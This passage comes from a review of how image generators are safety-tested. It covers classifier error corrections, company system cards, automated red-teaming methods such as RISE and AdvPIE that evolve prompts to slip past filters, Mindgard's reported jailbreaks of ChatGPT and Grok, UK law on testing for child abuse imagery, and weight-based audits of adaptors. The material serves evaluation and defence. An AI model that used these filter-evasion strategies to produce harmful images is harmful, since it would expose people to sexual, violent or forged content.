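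precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. The same detector had a precision of 91 percent on a collection where 82 percent of the items were ones it was meant to detect, and 18 percent on a collection where only 10.5 percent were.

Sexual pictures made up 39 percent of Google's test and about 12 percent of the rated pictures in the caption study. With unchanged error rates, that difference would lower ShieldGemma's precision from 88 to about 61 percent, still far above the 10 percent found in the caption study, and would not lower recall. Google's policy is also narrower, covering only explicit or graphic sexual content, but leaving out the caption study's mild pictures raises recall only to 21.0 percent. ShieldGemma did well in Google's test, so its AUC of 0.50 in the caption study suggests that the two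 teams may have set it up differently. The caption study is therefore weak evidence about how well ShieldGemma works.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that moderation tools do badly on generated pictures because their makers trained them mainly on real ones. Friedrich and colleagues report that four image checkers agreed much more closely on 1.5 million web photographs than on generated pictures. This seems to be only weak support, because nearly all the photographs were safe and the checkers could agree by passing them. The checkers seldom agreed on which photographs were unsafe. Individually they flagged 0.94, 1.18, 1.07 and 3.38 percent of the photographs, which would total 6.6 percent with no overlap, and together they flagged 6.1 percent.

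### Correcting for the missed pictures

If a tester knows a tool's precision and recall, it seems possible to correct for the pictures it misses. Suppose a tool flags 20 percent of a set of pictures as showing rain, with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall. Then 18 percent of all the pictures are rainy ones that the tool caught. Since it catches only 60 percent of them, the true share is 18 / 0.6, or 30 percent. In general,

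true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

For OpenAI's tool on sexual content, the correction multiplies the flagged share by 0.982 / 0.304, or about 3.2. The table applies it to the pictures from sexual prompts. The flagged shares come from the full set of pictures, and the human figures come from 50 pictures per generator.

| Generator | Flagged | Corrected estimate | Harmful according to people |
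|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 10.6% | 34% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 10.4% | 34% | 36% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 10.4% | 34% | 66% |
| First community model | 45.8% | 148% | 54% |
| Second community model | 32.6% | 105% | 50% |

The correction works well for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. For FLUX.1-dev it gives about half the rate that people found, and for the community models it gives impossible results.

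Small samples do not explain these errors. For FLUX.1-dev, the 95 percent interval for the human figure is about 52 to 78 percent. The corrected estimate is between 27 and 43 percent across the paper's interval for recall (24.0 to 37.6 percent), so the two ranges do not overlap. For the first community model, the estimate is 120 percent even with the highest recall in that interval.

The error comes from using one recall figure for all five generators. To match the human ratings, the tool would need a recall of about 15 percent on FLUX.1-dev's pictures and 83 percent on those of the first community model. Recall may differ because the community models produce more explicit pictures, which the tool detects more easily. Recall over the whole sample did rise from 30.4 to 44.4 percent when the team left out the mild pictures, but the paper does not report severity by generator.

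The recall figure also covers pictures from every kind of prompt. About a third of the sexual pictures came from prompts for other categories, and the tool may have missed more of those. Its recall on pictures from sexual prompts alone could therefore be higher, at most about 47 percent. Using that figure would lower the estimate for the first community model to 96 percent, which is possible but still far too high. It would also lower the estimate for FLUX.1-dev to 22 percent, even further from the human result.

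A more careful formula does not solve the problem. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the correction based on true and false positive rates that Chouldechova and colleagues also give. They add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test and the measurement of the judge's errors. Because OpenAI's tool raised almost no false alarms on sexual content, their formula gives nearly the same estimates, 34 percent for FLUX.1-dev and 151 percent for the first community model. Their method cuts off intervals at 0 and 100 percent. Cutting off the estimate too would give 100 percent for a generator whose true rate is probably near 54, and would hide the impossible value that shows something went wrong.

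In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when testers use one set of error rates to correct a judge's marks for different models. In one experiment, a judge marked two language models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with shared error rates made the comparison worse, putting the first model 33.0 points behind.

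The size of such errors depends on Youden's *J*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A mismatch in the error rates grows by a factor of 1/*J*. For OpenAI's tool on sexual content, *J* is about 0.30, so mismatches more than triple. Fiedler advises testers to report *J* for each model and to weaken their claims if it is low or differs between models.

A safer method, and the most dependable in Fiedler's experiments, starts from human ratings of each model's own output. In its simplest form,

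estimate = human rate in the sample + (flagged share in the full set − flagged share in the sample).

Suppose people see rain in 66 percent of a generator's sampled pictures, and a tool flags 12 percent of the sample and 10 percent of the full set. The estimate is 66 + (10 − 12), or 64 percent. The tool's low recall does little harm to the estimate, because the tool only adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the full set. The method requires a new set of human ratings for every generator.

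### Flagged shares as lower bounds

Giakoumoglou and colleagues treat the share of pictures flagged by a high-precision tool as a lower bound on the true share, rather than applying the correction. For sexual prompts, this bound holds for all five generators, since people found more sexual pictures than the tool flagged.

Even if a tool has high precision on one set of pictures, the share it flags in another set may be higher than the true share of harmful pictures. The correction formula implies that the flagged share is too low only when recall is lower than precision, and precision falls as harmful pictures become rarer. Rekognition flagged between 1.4 and 2.3 percent of the pictures from unaltered captions as violent, while people found violence in 0.4 percent of their sample. Across all the rated pictures, the tool wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the non-violent ones. That error rate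 would account for nearly all the flags on pictures from unaltered captions, and only about one in ten of those flags would be correct, even though the tool's precision across all the rated pictures was 93.7 percent.

A lower bound can also be correct but uninformative. Rekognition detected none of the stereotyped pictures, so its recall was zero and the correction would divide by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tests language models as judges of customer-service conversations, likewise finds that if a judge flags nothing, no reweighting of its verdicts can recover the true rate.

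Lower bounds also don't show which generator is worse. For sexual prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged the first community model's pictures more than four times as often as FLUX.1-dev's, although people found more sexual pictures from FLUX.1-dev. For gore, the paper says that OpenAI's tool and Rekognition rank the generators the same way, but its figures contradict this. OpenAI's tool flagged 57.6 percent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 33.2 percent of those from version 3.5, which would make version 3.5 look safer to a developer who used only that tool. Rekognition flagged 56.3 and 76.6 percent, respectively, and people found 74 and 98 percent harmful.

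## 2026: testing commercial image generators

Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched off the filters on their open generators, so they could look at every picture. Commercial services keep their filters on and withhold whatever they block, so only the company can measure each safeguard separately. OpenAI published such measurements in 2026. Google's documents for its image generators describe safety tests but give no results.

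### OpenAI's tests of its own products

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with 3,112 prompts that the company designed to make the product break its policy. The generator drew a picture for each prompt, and an automated grader judged each picture ten times to reach a consensus. OpenAI then determined which of the violating pictures its prompt and image checks would have stopped.

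The product has a standard mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before producing a picture. The table shows the share, calculated from OpenAI's counts, of pictures that would have broken the policy and still reached the user.

| Safeguards switched on | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt checks only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image checks only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
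| Both | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The image checks stopped more than the prompt checks. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found the opposite, but its prompts were plainly worded, which made them easier for text filters to catch. OpenAI's image check is also a reasoning model rather than a small classifier.

Using both image checks and prompt checks helps most when they miss different pictures. In standard mode, the image checks missed 12.7 percent of the violating pictures and the prompt checks missed 22.8 percent. If these misses were unrelated, 0.127 × 0.228, or 2.9 percent, would have gotten past both. The observed figure was 3.9 percent, so a picture that gets past one layer is slightly more likely to get past the other.

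Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one. But the two layers missed 12.5 percent of the violating pictures it did produce, perhaps because it had already avoided the obvious ones. These effects nearly cancel out, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 percent could easily be chance.

In September, OpenAI tested version 2.0 again as a baseline for ChatGPT Images 2.5. It found that 1.64 percent of the prompts led to a violating picture that the user would have seen, almost twice the April figure for standard mode. The increase could come from harder prompts or a stricter grader rather than a change in the product, so the two cards are a poor guide to whether it became safer between April and September.

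Comparisons within the September card are more reliable because every version received the same prompts. The rates for the two 2.5 models were 1.09 and 1.41 percent, both lower than the baseline. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is based only on the prompts where two versions had different outcomes, and found no significant difference in how often the versions showed violating pictures, either overall or in any category.

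The small numbers of failures help explain this. For sexual prompts, the published percentages would fit a set of 193 prompts, with one violating picture from the better 2.5 model and four from version 2.0. For extremism, both 2.5 models had a failure rate of 0.00 percent, but the percentages could come from as few as 39 prompts. Zero failures in 39 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 percent.

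Neither card states whether people or a language model wrote the prompts, and the April card doesn't split its results by category. Neither card compares the grader with human ratings, and ten judgements by one grader reduce its random errors but not its consistent ones. Both cards leave out over-refusal, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o in 2025, so a reader can't tell how many acceptable requests the company blocked to reach these rates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for version 2.6, so the September figures don't describe the newest product.

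### Google's model cards

Three Google DeepMind documents cover Google's image generators, which are called Nano Banana. *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers Nano Banana Pro, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers Nano Banana 2, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) covers a lighter version of Nano Banana 2. All three list the same four kinds of safety work: automated and human evaluations during development, red-teaming by specialist teams, tests by evaluators outside the development team, and a review before release.

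The cards also list the same six policy areas, including hate speech and sexually explicit content. Graphic violence isn't a separate area, although harassment includes encouraging violence against people. The cards don't report how many test prompts were used, who or what wrote them, or how often they led to a forbidden picture. The card for the lighter version does compare that version's picture quality with that of eight other models on 13 tests, with error margins.

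This does not show that Google tests less than OpenAI, but an outsider cannot check the results or tell if a new version does worse than the last.

### RISE and its human-checked results

In *RISE*, researchers at the company White Circle tested both companies' products from outside. A language model writes general strategies for composing prompts, tries them on the target, and revises them according to the scores, whereas FLIRT and ICER learn from individual prompts that have worked. The team supplied a definition of each violation and a few one-sentence scenarios, but no prompts known to work.

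The team first had people rate about 1,300 pictures and compared several automated judges with those ratings. Only pictures that people called explicit violations counted as harmful. The table gives precision and recall for nudity on three services. The first judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team gave detailed criteria.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with detailed criteria | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% | 68% / 71% |
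| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% | 71% / 24% |
| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 22% / 9% | 80% / 19% |

NudeNet and Q16, which many studies since 2022 relied on, missed most of the violations in five of the six comparisons. Even the best judge was wrong about at least a third of the pictures it flagged, so the team had people confirm the successes for nudity. On DALL·E 3, this lowered the success rate from 24.4 to 13.3 percent. The judge chose which pictures people reviewed, so the confirmed rates probably exclude violations it missed.

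For most of the other results, the team multiplied the judge's rate by its precision. For all results, a prompt counted as a success if at least one of its three pictures did.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, confirmed by people | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
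| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The rows do not rank the services fairly. The team used a different writer model for self-injury and graphic violence on DALL·E 3, and some runs were shorter than others. The adjustment removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful pictures that the judge missed. On hate, human raters agreed only weakly (kappa 0.24), and the precision for two of the three services comes from a single rater. All the raters belonged to the research team, which had an interest in the outcome.

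GPT-Image-2 is the version of ChatGPT Images 2.0 that developers use, so these rates can be set beside the baseline in OpenAI's September card:

| Category | OpenAI's own test | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content or nudity | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Violence | 1.93% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 31.0% |

Some gap is expected because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while RISE adapted its prompts to the service over thousands of requests and allowed three pictures each. ChatGPT also checks requests before they reach the image system, and developers may not get the same protection. But these differences apply to nudity too, where the two rates are close. The gap is widest for hate, the category raters agree on least, so much of that gap probably comes from differences in what each team counts as hateful.

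White Circle also rescored earlier methods with its calibrated judge. In one run, 55 of 75 prompts succeeded according to the method's own judge, but only five did according to the calibrated one. Several methods with published successes on DALL·E 3 had none that people could confirm. The reproductions were best-effort, and some of the original methods depended on private data, so a few methods may have scored lower than they should have. White Circle does not report retesting GenBreak, whose rates for nudity on commercial services were far higher, but GenBreak used NudeNet as one of its judges.

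Better feedback during training helped only partly. When the calibrated judge supplied the reward, one older method reached 13.0 percent on a local generator with a lenient filter. It scored zero on the same generator with a strict filter, whether the team had trained it on the lenient version or the strict one. A high rate against an open model with weak filters is therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform against a commercial service.

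### One prompt that worked on ChatGPT and Grok

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had found a failure in ChatGPT. A simple prompt could make the latest public version produce sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carried the BBC's story. The people in the images were artificial adults.

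Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI first sent an automated reply and then attempted a fix that did not hold. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it, and told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards to prevent such output. MyJoyOnline, which also carried the BBC's story, adds that OpenAI had introduced new safeguards and was still monitoring the problem. Mindgard published its own account on 22 June. Malwarebytes did not link to it, partly because of the images and partly because OpenAI had apparently still not answered the May report.

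In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had obtained similar pictures from Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, with a prompt that did not openly ask for them.

Mindgard's work shows a fault but doesn't give a success rate for either product, and a handful of pictures could not support one. A fault like this can be a serious problem in use even when the average failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is low. In a set of 3,112, a prompt that fails every time adds only 0.03 percentage points to that rate, but any number of users can repeat it once someone shares it online.

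### Harmless-looking prompts

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, searched for prompts that look innocent but lead to harmful pictures, as ART had done in 2024. Their system, AdvPIE, started from 330 harmless prompts written by GPT-4o, 30 for each of 11 categories. A writer model revised each prompt over 20 rounds, using a judge's comments on both the text and the picture.

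On open generators, a prompt counted as a success if a text filter passed it and a judge flagged at least one of its three pictures. For the commercial Stable Diffusion service, the team relied on the service's own filter. The success rate there depended almost entirely on the judge:

| Judge | Success rate on the Stable Diffusion service |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50.5% |
| LLaVA Guard | 38.0% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 1.2% |

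Gemma 3 gives the highest rate, but it is the least independent judge because it also supplied the comments that guided the search. GenBreak has the same weakness. SafeSearch covers few categories and flags pictures conservatively, so its rate is probably much too low.

Three people also rated prompts and pictures from four open generators. They looked for a prompt that seemed harmless together with a picture that was harmful:

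| Generator | Gemma 3 | At least one rater | Most raters | All three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.5% | 34.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 36.5% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 37.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, since a prompt counted as a success if Gemma 3 flagged any of its three pictures, while the raters judged pictures one at a time. If every picture had the same independent chance of success, FLUX's 58.7 percent would correspond to about 25 percent for a single picture, which is still more than twice the share on which most raters agreed.

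The raters' majority verdicts also do not show the pattern in the automatic rates, where the two newer generators look far less safe than the two older ones, which had extra safety training. Raters did confirm AdvPIE's lead over ART, FLIRT and another earlier method on all four generators, so the automated judges were better at comparing methods than at measuring risk.

AdvPIE supports the argument that a test made only of openly harmful requests is incomplete, because a filter could block every such request and still pass an innocent-looking prompt that leads to a violent picture. Like ART, AdvPIE does not measure how often ordinary users would come across such innocent-looking prompts.

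### Harmless-looking pictures

A picture can also be harmful without showing nudity, blood or hateful symbols. For example, a forged weather record can support a false insurance claim. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional visual harm, meaning harm that comes from what a picture helps someone do.

They distinguished five such functions: guiding a dangerous action, fabricating evidence, imitating an app or website, imitating an authority, and making harmful content persuasive. They combined these with ten risk areas, including medical misinformation and fraud. Four agents built on the language model GPT-5.4 produced the prompts. The first chose a combination that the set still lacked, the second designed a scenario, the third wrote the prompt, and the fourth reviewed it and could send it back up to three times. Five people then judged each prompt that passed review,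 and at least four had to accept it. This left 669 of the 750 candidates.

The reviewers checked whether each request was clear, harmful in purpose and correctly labelled. They did not require a request to have worked on any generator, which avoids the bias that such screening can introduce.

Eleven generators refused an average of 2.45 percent of the prompts. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38 percent, and Wan 2.7 Image least often, at 0.45 percent. Three language models scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful request, with an average of 4.46. Although GPT Image 2 refused most often, the pictures it did produce scored highest, at 4.93. On a sample of 300 pictures, the automated scores correlated strongly with human ratings, with coefficients of 0.89 to 0.94 across the study's three measures.

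Zhu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.96 between how closely a generator follows its prompts and how harmful its pictures are. They take this as a sign that more capable generators carry more of this risk. But the two measures overlap heavily, because every prompt asks for something harmful and a picture that follows it closely will nearly always score high for harm. How closely generators follow harmless prompts would have been a more independent measure of ability.

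Existing image checkers missed most of the harmful pictures. The team tested five checkers on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. From the picture alone, they caught between 1.6 and 44.0 percent of the harmful pictures. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6 percent of the harmful pictures and 5.5 percent of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy caught 62.6 percent of the harmful pictures. When the team had it look for each of the five functions separately, it caught 90.8 percent and raised no false alarms.

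That last method had an advantage because it checked for the same five functions that had guided the writing of the prompts. It could perform worse on harms outside this scheme. The main finding, which does not depend on this method, is that generators that block nudity may still produce a convincing forgery, and that a test set limited to nudity, violence and hate would not reveal this. OpenAI's own results are consistent with this. In its September test of the better 2.5 model, prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing led to a violating picture 2.86 percent of the time, the highest rate of any category.

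### Test prompts and real misuse

Zhu and colleagues caution that their prompts do not reflect how often people make such requests, and OpenAI gives the same warning about its own. The mix of categories can change an overall rate considerably:

overall rate = Σ share of requests in a category × failure rate in that category

In RISE, GPT-Image-2 had failure rates of 3.3 percent for nudity, 19.1 percent for violence and 31.0 percent for hate, so its overall rate depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of prompts in each category, the overall rate would be about 18 percent. If 90 percent of real requests concerned nudity and the other two categories had 5 percent each, it would be about 5 percent. It is unclear whether either mix matches real use, because companies seldom publish what their users ask for.

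Changing the weights cannot help if the set leaves out a type of misuse. In January 2026, after Grok gained a new image-editing feature on X, many people used it to sexualise photographs of real people. Value The Markets' *Concerns Regarding AI Models and Content Generation* reports around 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them showing minors. These figures are secondhand and depend heavily on what counts as sexualised, so they indicate the scale at best.

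An editing request consists of an image and an instruction, and the harm can come from the combination. Suppose a service forbids adding rain to photographs of real people. The instruction "Make it rain" is then acceptable for a drawing of a castle but forbidden for a photograph of a neighbour. A filter that checks only the text has to treat both requests the same way. A text-only test includes no images, so it could not show whether the service's checks on uploaded images work.

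The usual scoring rules also fit this misuse badly. Schramowski and colleagues had NudeNet count only exposed genitalia when they tested I2P, and RISE counts only explicit violations. A picture of a real woman whose clothing a stranger has altered may meet neither threshold and still harm her. Recognizing that harm would require evidence that she exists and did not agree to the edit, which the picture alone cannot provide.

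OpenAI's September test includes requests with uploaded images and compromising depictions of real people. The company puts them in an "other" category with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards, and reports one combined failure rate of 1.64 percent for the better 2.5 model. That average could hide a high failure rate for edited photographs. This rate matters for ChatGPT too, because earlier research by Mindgard showed that it could produce nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, but MyJoyOnline reports that the researchers showed the BBC a new image made by another method.

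Testers could test image editing by pairing each instruction with several pictures, such as a drawing, a photograph of a consenting adult and an artificial face. Using artificial faces avoids involving real people, but it would not test a safeguard that recognises well-known people.

### Why testers still use text alone

Text-only tests need no photographs of real people, so they cannot produce a degrading picture of someone who never agreed to take part. The same set also works on more products, because every image service accepts text but not all accept uploads. Text-only tests also have fewer variables. If a service fails on a text prompt, the cause must lie in how it handled the words or checked the result, whereas a failure when editing a photograph could also depend on the lighting, the pose or the person's identity.

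A fixed set of prompts is easy to rerun after an update, and it let OpenAI compare three models on identical prompts. The comparison was informative even though the prompts do not resemble ordinary traffic. A set meant to find faults should overrepresent rare and severe requests, because a representative sample might include too few of them to reveal anything.

Commercial services also remain vulnerable to text prompts. Mindgard's prompt worked on two of them, and RISE obtained violating pictures in all five categories from each of its three main targets without uploading a photograph.

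## Testing for sexual images of children without making them

Testers usually write prompts, generate images and judge the results. They cannot do this for sexual images of children, because making such an image is a crime in many countries, even to test a safeguard. Keeping the image for evaluation may be a further offence.

Testers who mean to cover only adult nudity can break the same laws by accident. The nudity category doesn't specify age, so a writer model told only to produce "nudity" may write about people under 18, or leave their age unstated so that it depends on the generator. Automated feedback from a judge such as NudeNet doesn't correct this, because NudeNet doesn't estimate age.

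### Excluding minors from the text

Testers have to filter the text of prompts before the image generator receives it. A list of forbidden words works poorly, because prompts that leave age open contain none of them. A stricter rule lets a prompt through only if the text makes clear that everyone in it is an adult. This discards many acceptable prompts, but a tester can easily replace them.

In a loop such as FLIRT, each new prompt needs its own check, because a small revision can remove the detail that made someone's age clear. Rejected prompts should also stay out of the list of exemplars.

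Even a good check lets some rule-breaking prompts through if the run is long enough. Suppose 1 in 1,000 nudity prompts breaks the rule and the check catches 99 percent of those. The expected number of misses is 0.02 in a set of 2,000 prompts, but 5 in a set of 500,000, the number of questions that Perez and colleagues generated for their chatbot. At ten pictures per prompt, those 5 misses would produce 50 pictures. A person can read all 2,000 prompts before the test starts, but can hardly read 500,000.

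The generator may also draw someone who looks younger than the prompt describes. Under the UK's Protection of Children Act 1978, a computer-made picture that gives the impression of a person under 18 counts as showing a child, whatever the prompt specified. Anyone testing a generator for adult nudity therefore needs legal advice before starting, including on what to do if such a picture appears. A tester who only wants to measure how many prompts pass a filter can avoid the problem by leaving the generator disconnected.

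### The law in the United Kingdom

Creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is already illegal in the UK, and the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that this includes images made with AI. The ban also kept developers from testing their products. According to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament, they could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

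To get round this, the government proposed in November 2025 to let ministers designate authorised testers, including AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online (press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The bill then before Parliament already had a narrower power, limited to investigating generators of child abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) set out a wider power that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

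Parliament passed the bill in spring 2026. The table gives the position as of 25 August 2026, based on the published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Older offences of making, distributing or possessing child abuse images | In force |
| Power to create a defence for authorised testers (sections 111 and 112) | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| New offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images (sections 72 to 74) | Not yet in force |
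| Wider ban on possessing guidance about creating such images (sections 75 and 76) | Not yet in force |

Section 111 protects no tester until a minister creates the defence through regulations, and the defence then covers only people the minister has authorised. Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and that testing would have strict safeguards (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

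The power covers testing whether someone has built or adapted technology to create prohibited material. It also covers testing whether a product could create such material, and those products would include ordinary commercial image generators. The regulations may attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable with a fine.

Section 112 lists the offences the defence can apply to. Some concern only adults, such as possessing extreme pornography or requesting a fake intimate picture of a real person. Testers who have excluded minors from their prompts may therefore still need an authorisation for some of their work.

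The new offence concerning image generators carries up to five years in prison. The Home Office says the offence targets people who optimise a model for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. But researchers would have to possess such a model to examine it, and the testing defence is one way for ministers to permit that. Section 255 of the Act lets ministers in London and Edinburgh and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice set the starting date.

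The ban on guidance is relevant to test prompts because it applies to text. The UK already prohibits possessing advice on sexually abusing children, and the new sections extend this to advice on creating sexual images of children. It is unclear from the wording whether a collection of test prompts could count as advice. Section 112 lists this offence, so regulations could protect an authorised tester who has to hold such text.

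### The law in the United States and Germany

The US federal definition of child pornography (18 U.S.C. § 2256) includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) go further and describe any attempt to generate child sexual abuse material as unlawful in the United States, regardless of intent or success. They cite a general paper on evaluating dangerous AI capabilities for this claim, not a statute or court ruling, so it is a poor guide to the exact limits of the offence. It does show how a team working closely with child-safety specialists understood its own position. The team ruled out generating such material and looked for another method.

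*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, finds that liability for generating sexual images of children may extend beyond the user to those responsible for the model.

### Examining a model without producing a picture

In July 2026, Adam Zewe reported in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT had found a way to test, without generating anything, whether an image generator can make sexual images of children. They developed it with Boston University and Thorn, a child-safety charity that makes detection software.

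The method examines adaptors, small files that change what an open image generator draws. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual way to make one, leaves the generator's original weights *W* as they are and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

An adaptor takes little computing power to train and is easy to share. Most are harmless, such as those that imitate watercolours, but offenders train others to produce abuse images. One large sharing platform reports hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in one month, far too many for people to test with prompts, even where that is legal.

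The technique, Gaussian probing, relies on the way these generators work. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. The auditor does the following:

1. Draw a sample of random noise and give it to the generator with the adaptor attached, without any prompt.
2. Let the generator run for a number of steps, and record the activity in some of its inner layers at each one.
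3. Repeat this with many noise samples and average the recordings.
4. Pass the average to a simple classifier that has learned from adaptors of known types.

For *m* noise samples ν and *T* steps, the average in its simplest form is

Φ(Δ) = (1/*mT*) Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ),

where Δ is the adaptor's change to the weights and *H*ₜ is the recorded activity at step *t*. The auditor never converts the generator's internal state into a picture. In the announcement, reproduced in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Suriyakumar adds that the team never runs the model all the way to the end. Stopping early could matter in the UK, where the 1978 Act treats stored data that someone could convert into a picture as a picture.

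Noise can reveal an adaptor's purpose because a small change to the weights shifts the inner activity roughly in proportion:

*H*ₜ(Δ, ν) − *H*ₜ(0, ν) ≈ *J*ₜΔ

Here *J*ₜ measures how sensitive the activity is to each weight. An adaptor trained on pictures of rain should push the activity towards rain even when the prompt doesn't mention rain. If adaptors trained on different collections of rainy pictures push it in similar directions, a simple classifier can learn to recognise them.

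The law also ruled out some alternatives. An earlier image-free audit needs a few sample pictures of the concept it looks for, and nobody could lawfully supply them here. Other researchers adjust the inputs to separate the groups as well as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues kept theirs random because adjusted inputs might lead the generator towards an illegal picture, and a court might see the adjustment as evidence of intent.

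### How well it worked

The team first ran a controlled test of the method on a legal subject. They trained 1,000 adaptors on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, which they had screened with Thorn's software to remove any child abuse material. They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that uses a compressed version of the adaptor's weights.

The classifier that read the weights did better than Gaussian probing for two of the three generators on adaptors trained on unfamiliar collections of pictures. But it could also tell apart adaptors trained on two different harmless collections, so it was partly recognising quirks of the collections. Gaussian probing was close to guessing on that task for the same two generators, as it should be if it responds to the subject of the pictures. A second check supports this. When the team made a superficial change to adaptors from a public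 platform, the weight-reading classifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's stayed above 0.92.

For the main test, authorised organisations gave the team access to adaptors specialised for child abuse images. The team never possessed the adaptors or the images used to train them, and it does not disclose how it gained access. Gaussian probing identified all the adaptors. The weight-reading classifier had an AUC of only 0.68 to 0.87, probably because it had so few training examples.

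The announcement reports 100 percent accuracy, but the figure measures only recall. It also comes from only 18 adaptors for one generator, 34 for another and 74 for the third. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of missing none of *n* adaptors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 5 percent level, the results therefore cannot rule out miss rates of up to about 15 percent for the first generator, 8 percent for the second and 4 percent for the third. These limits assume that the adaptors are independent. The evidence is weaker if a few people made most of them, and outsiders cannot check this because the adaptors' origin is, justifiably, secret.

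The method also wrongly classed some harmless adaptors as illegal: fewer than 1 percent for two of the generators and 4.2 percent for the third and largest. For that generator, computing limits and security rules restricted the team to 4 noise samples instead of 512. The method also flagged some adult adaptors, but the team cannot tell whether these were mistakes, since the adaptors' makers may have included illegal pictures in the training data.

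Even a small false alarm rate produces many wrong flags on a large platform. Suppose users upload 100,000 adaptors in a month and 100 are illegal. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method flags those 100 and 999 legal ones, so about one flag in 11 is correct. With a false alarm rate of 4.2 percent, about one in 43 is correct. Reviewers cannot settle a doubtful case by generating a picture, so they need other evidence, such as the adaptor's description or the pictures its maker has posted. The method is therefore better suited to choosing which uploads to hold for review than to deciding on its own that someone has committed a crime.

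### What the audit leaves untested

The announcement presents the method as a way to determine whether a model can produce child abuse images, but the paper tests only whether someone trained an adaptor directly on such material. A generator may be able to produce these images without an adaptor, and Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data did not fully remove this ability. They leave open whether their approach would work on a complete model, for which labelled examples would be much harder to find.

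The audit also needs access to the model's weights, so the owner of a commercial service could try something similar internally, but an outside evaluator could not. It does not test the service's filters either, which may block a request that the generator could fulfil. A developer who wants to know how often the whole system fails still has to send it requests, which is the kind of testing that the UK power would allow.

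Determined offenders will probably try to disguise their adaptors, but Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only one form of manipulation. Organisations may start using the method with Thorn, so the team asks anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately and publish only after a fix is in use.

In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), a second group proposes combining evidence from the model's parameters, its embeddings and the path its internal state takes during generation, again without producing pictures. The proposal has not yet been tested in controlled experiments.

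### Detection on a running service

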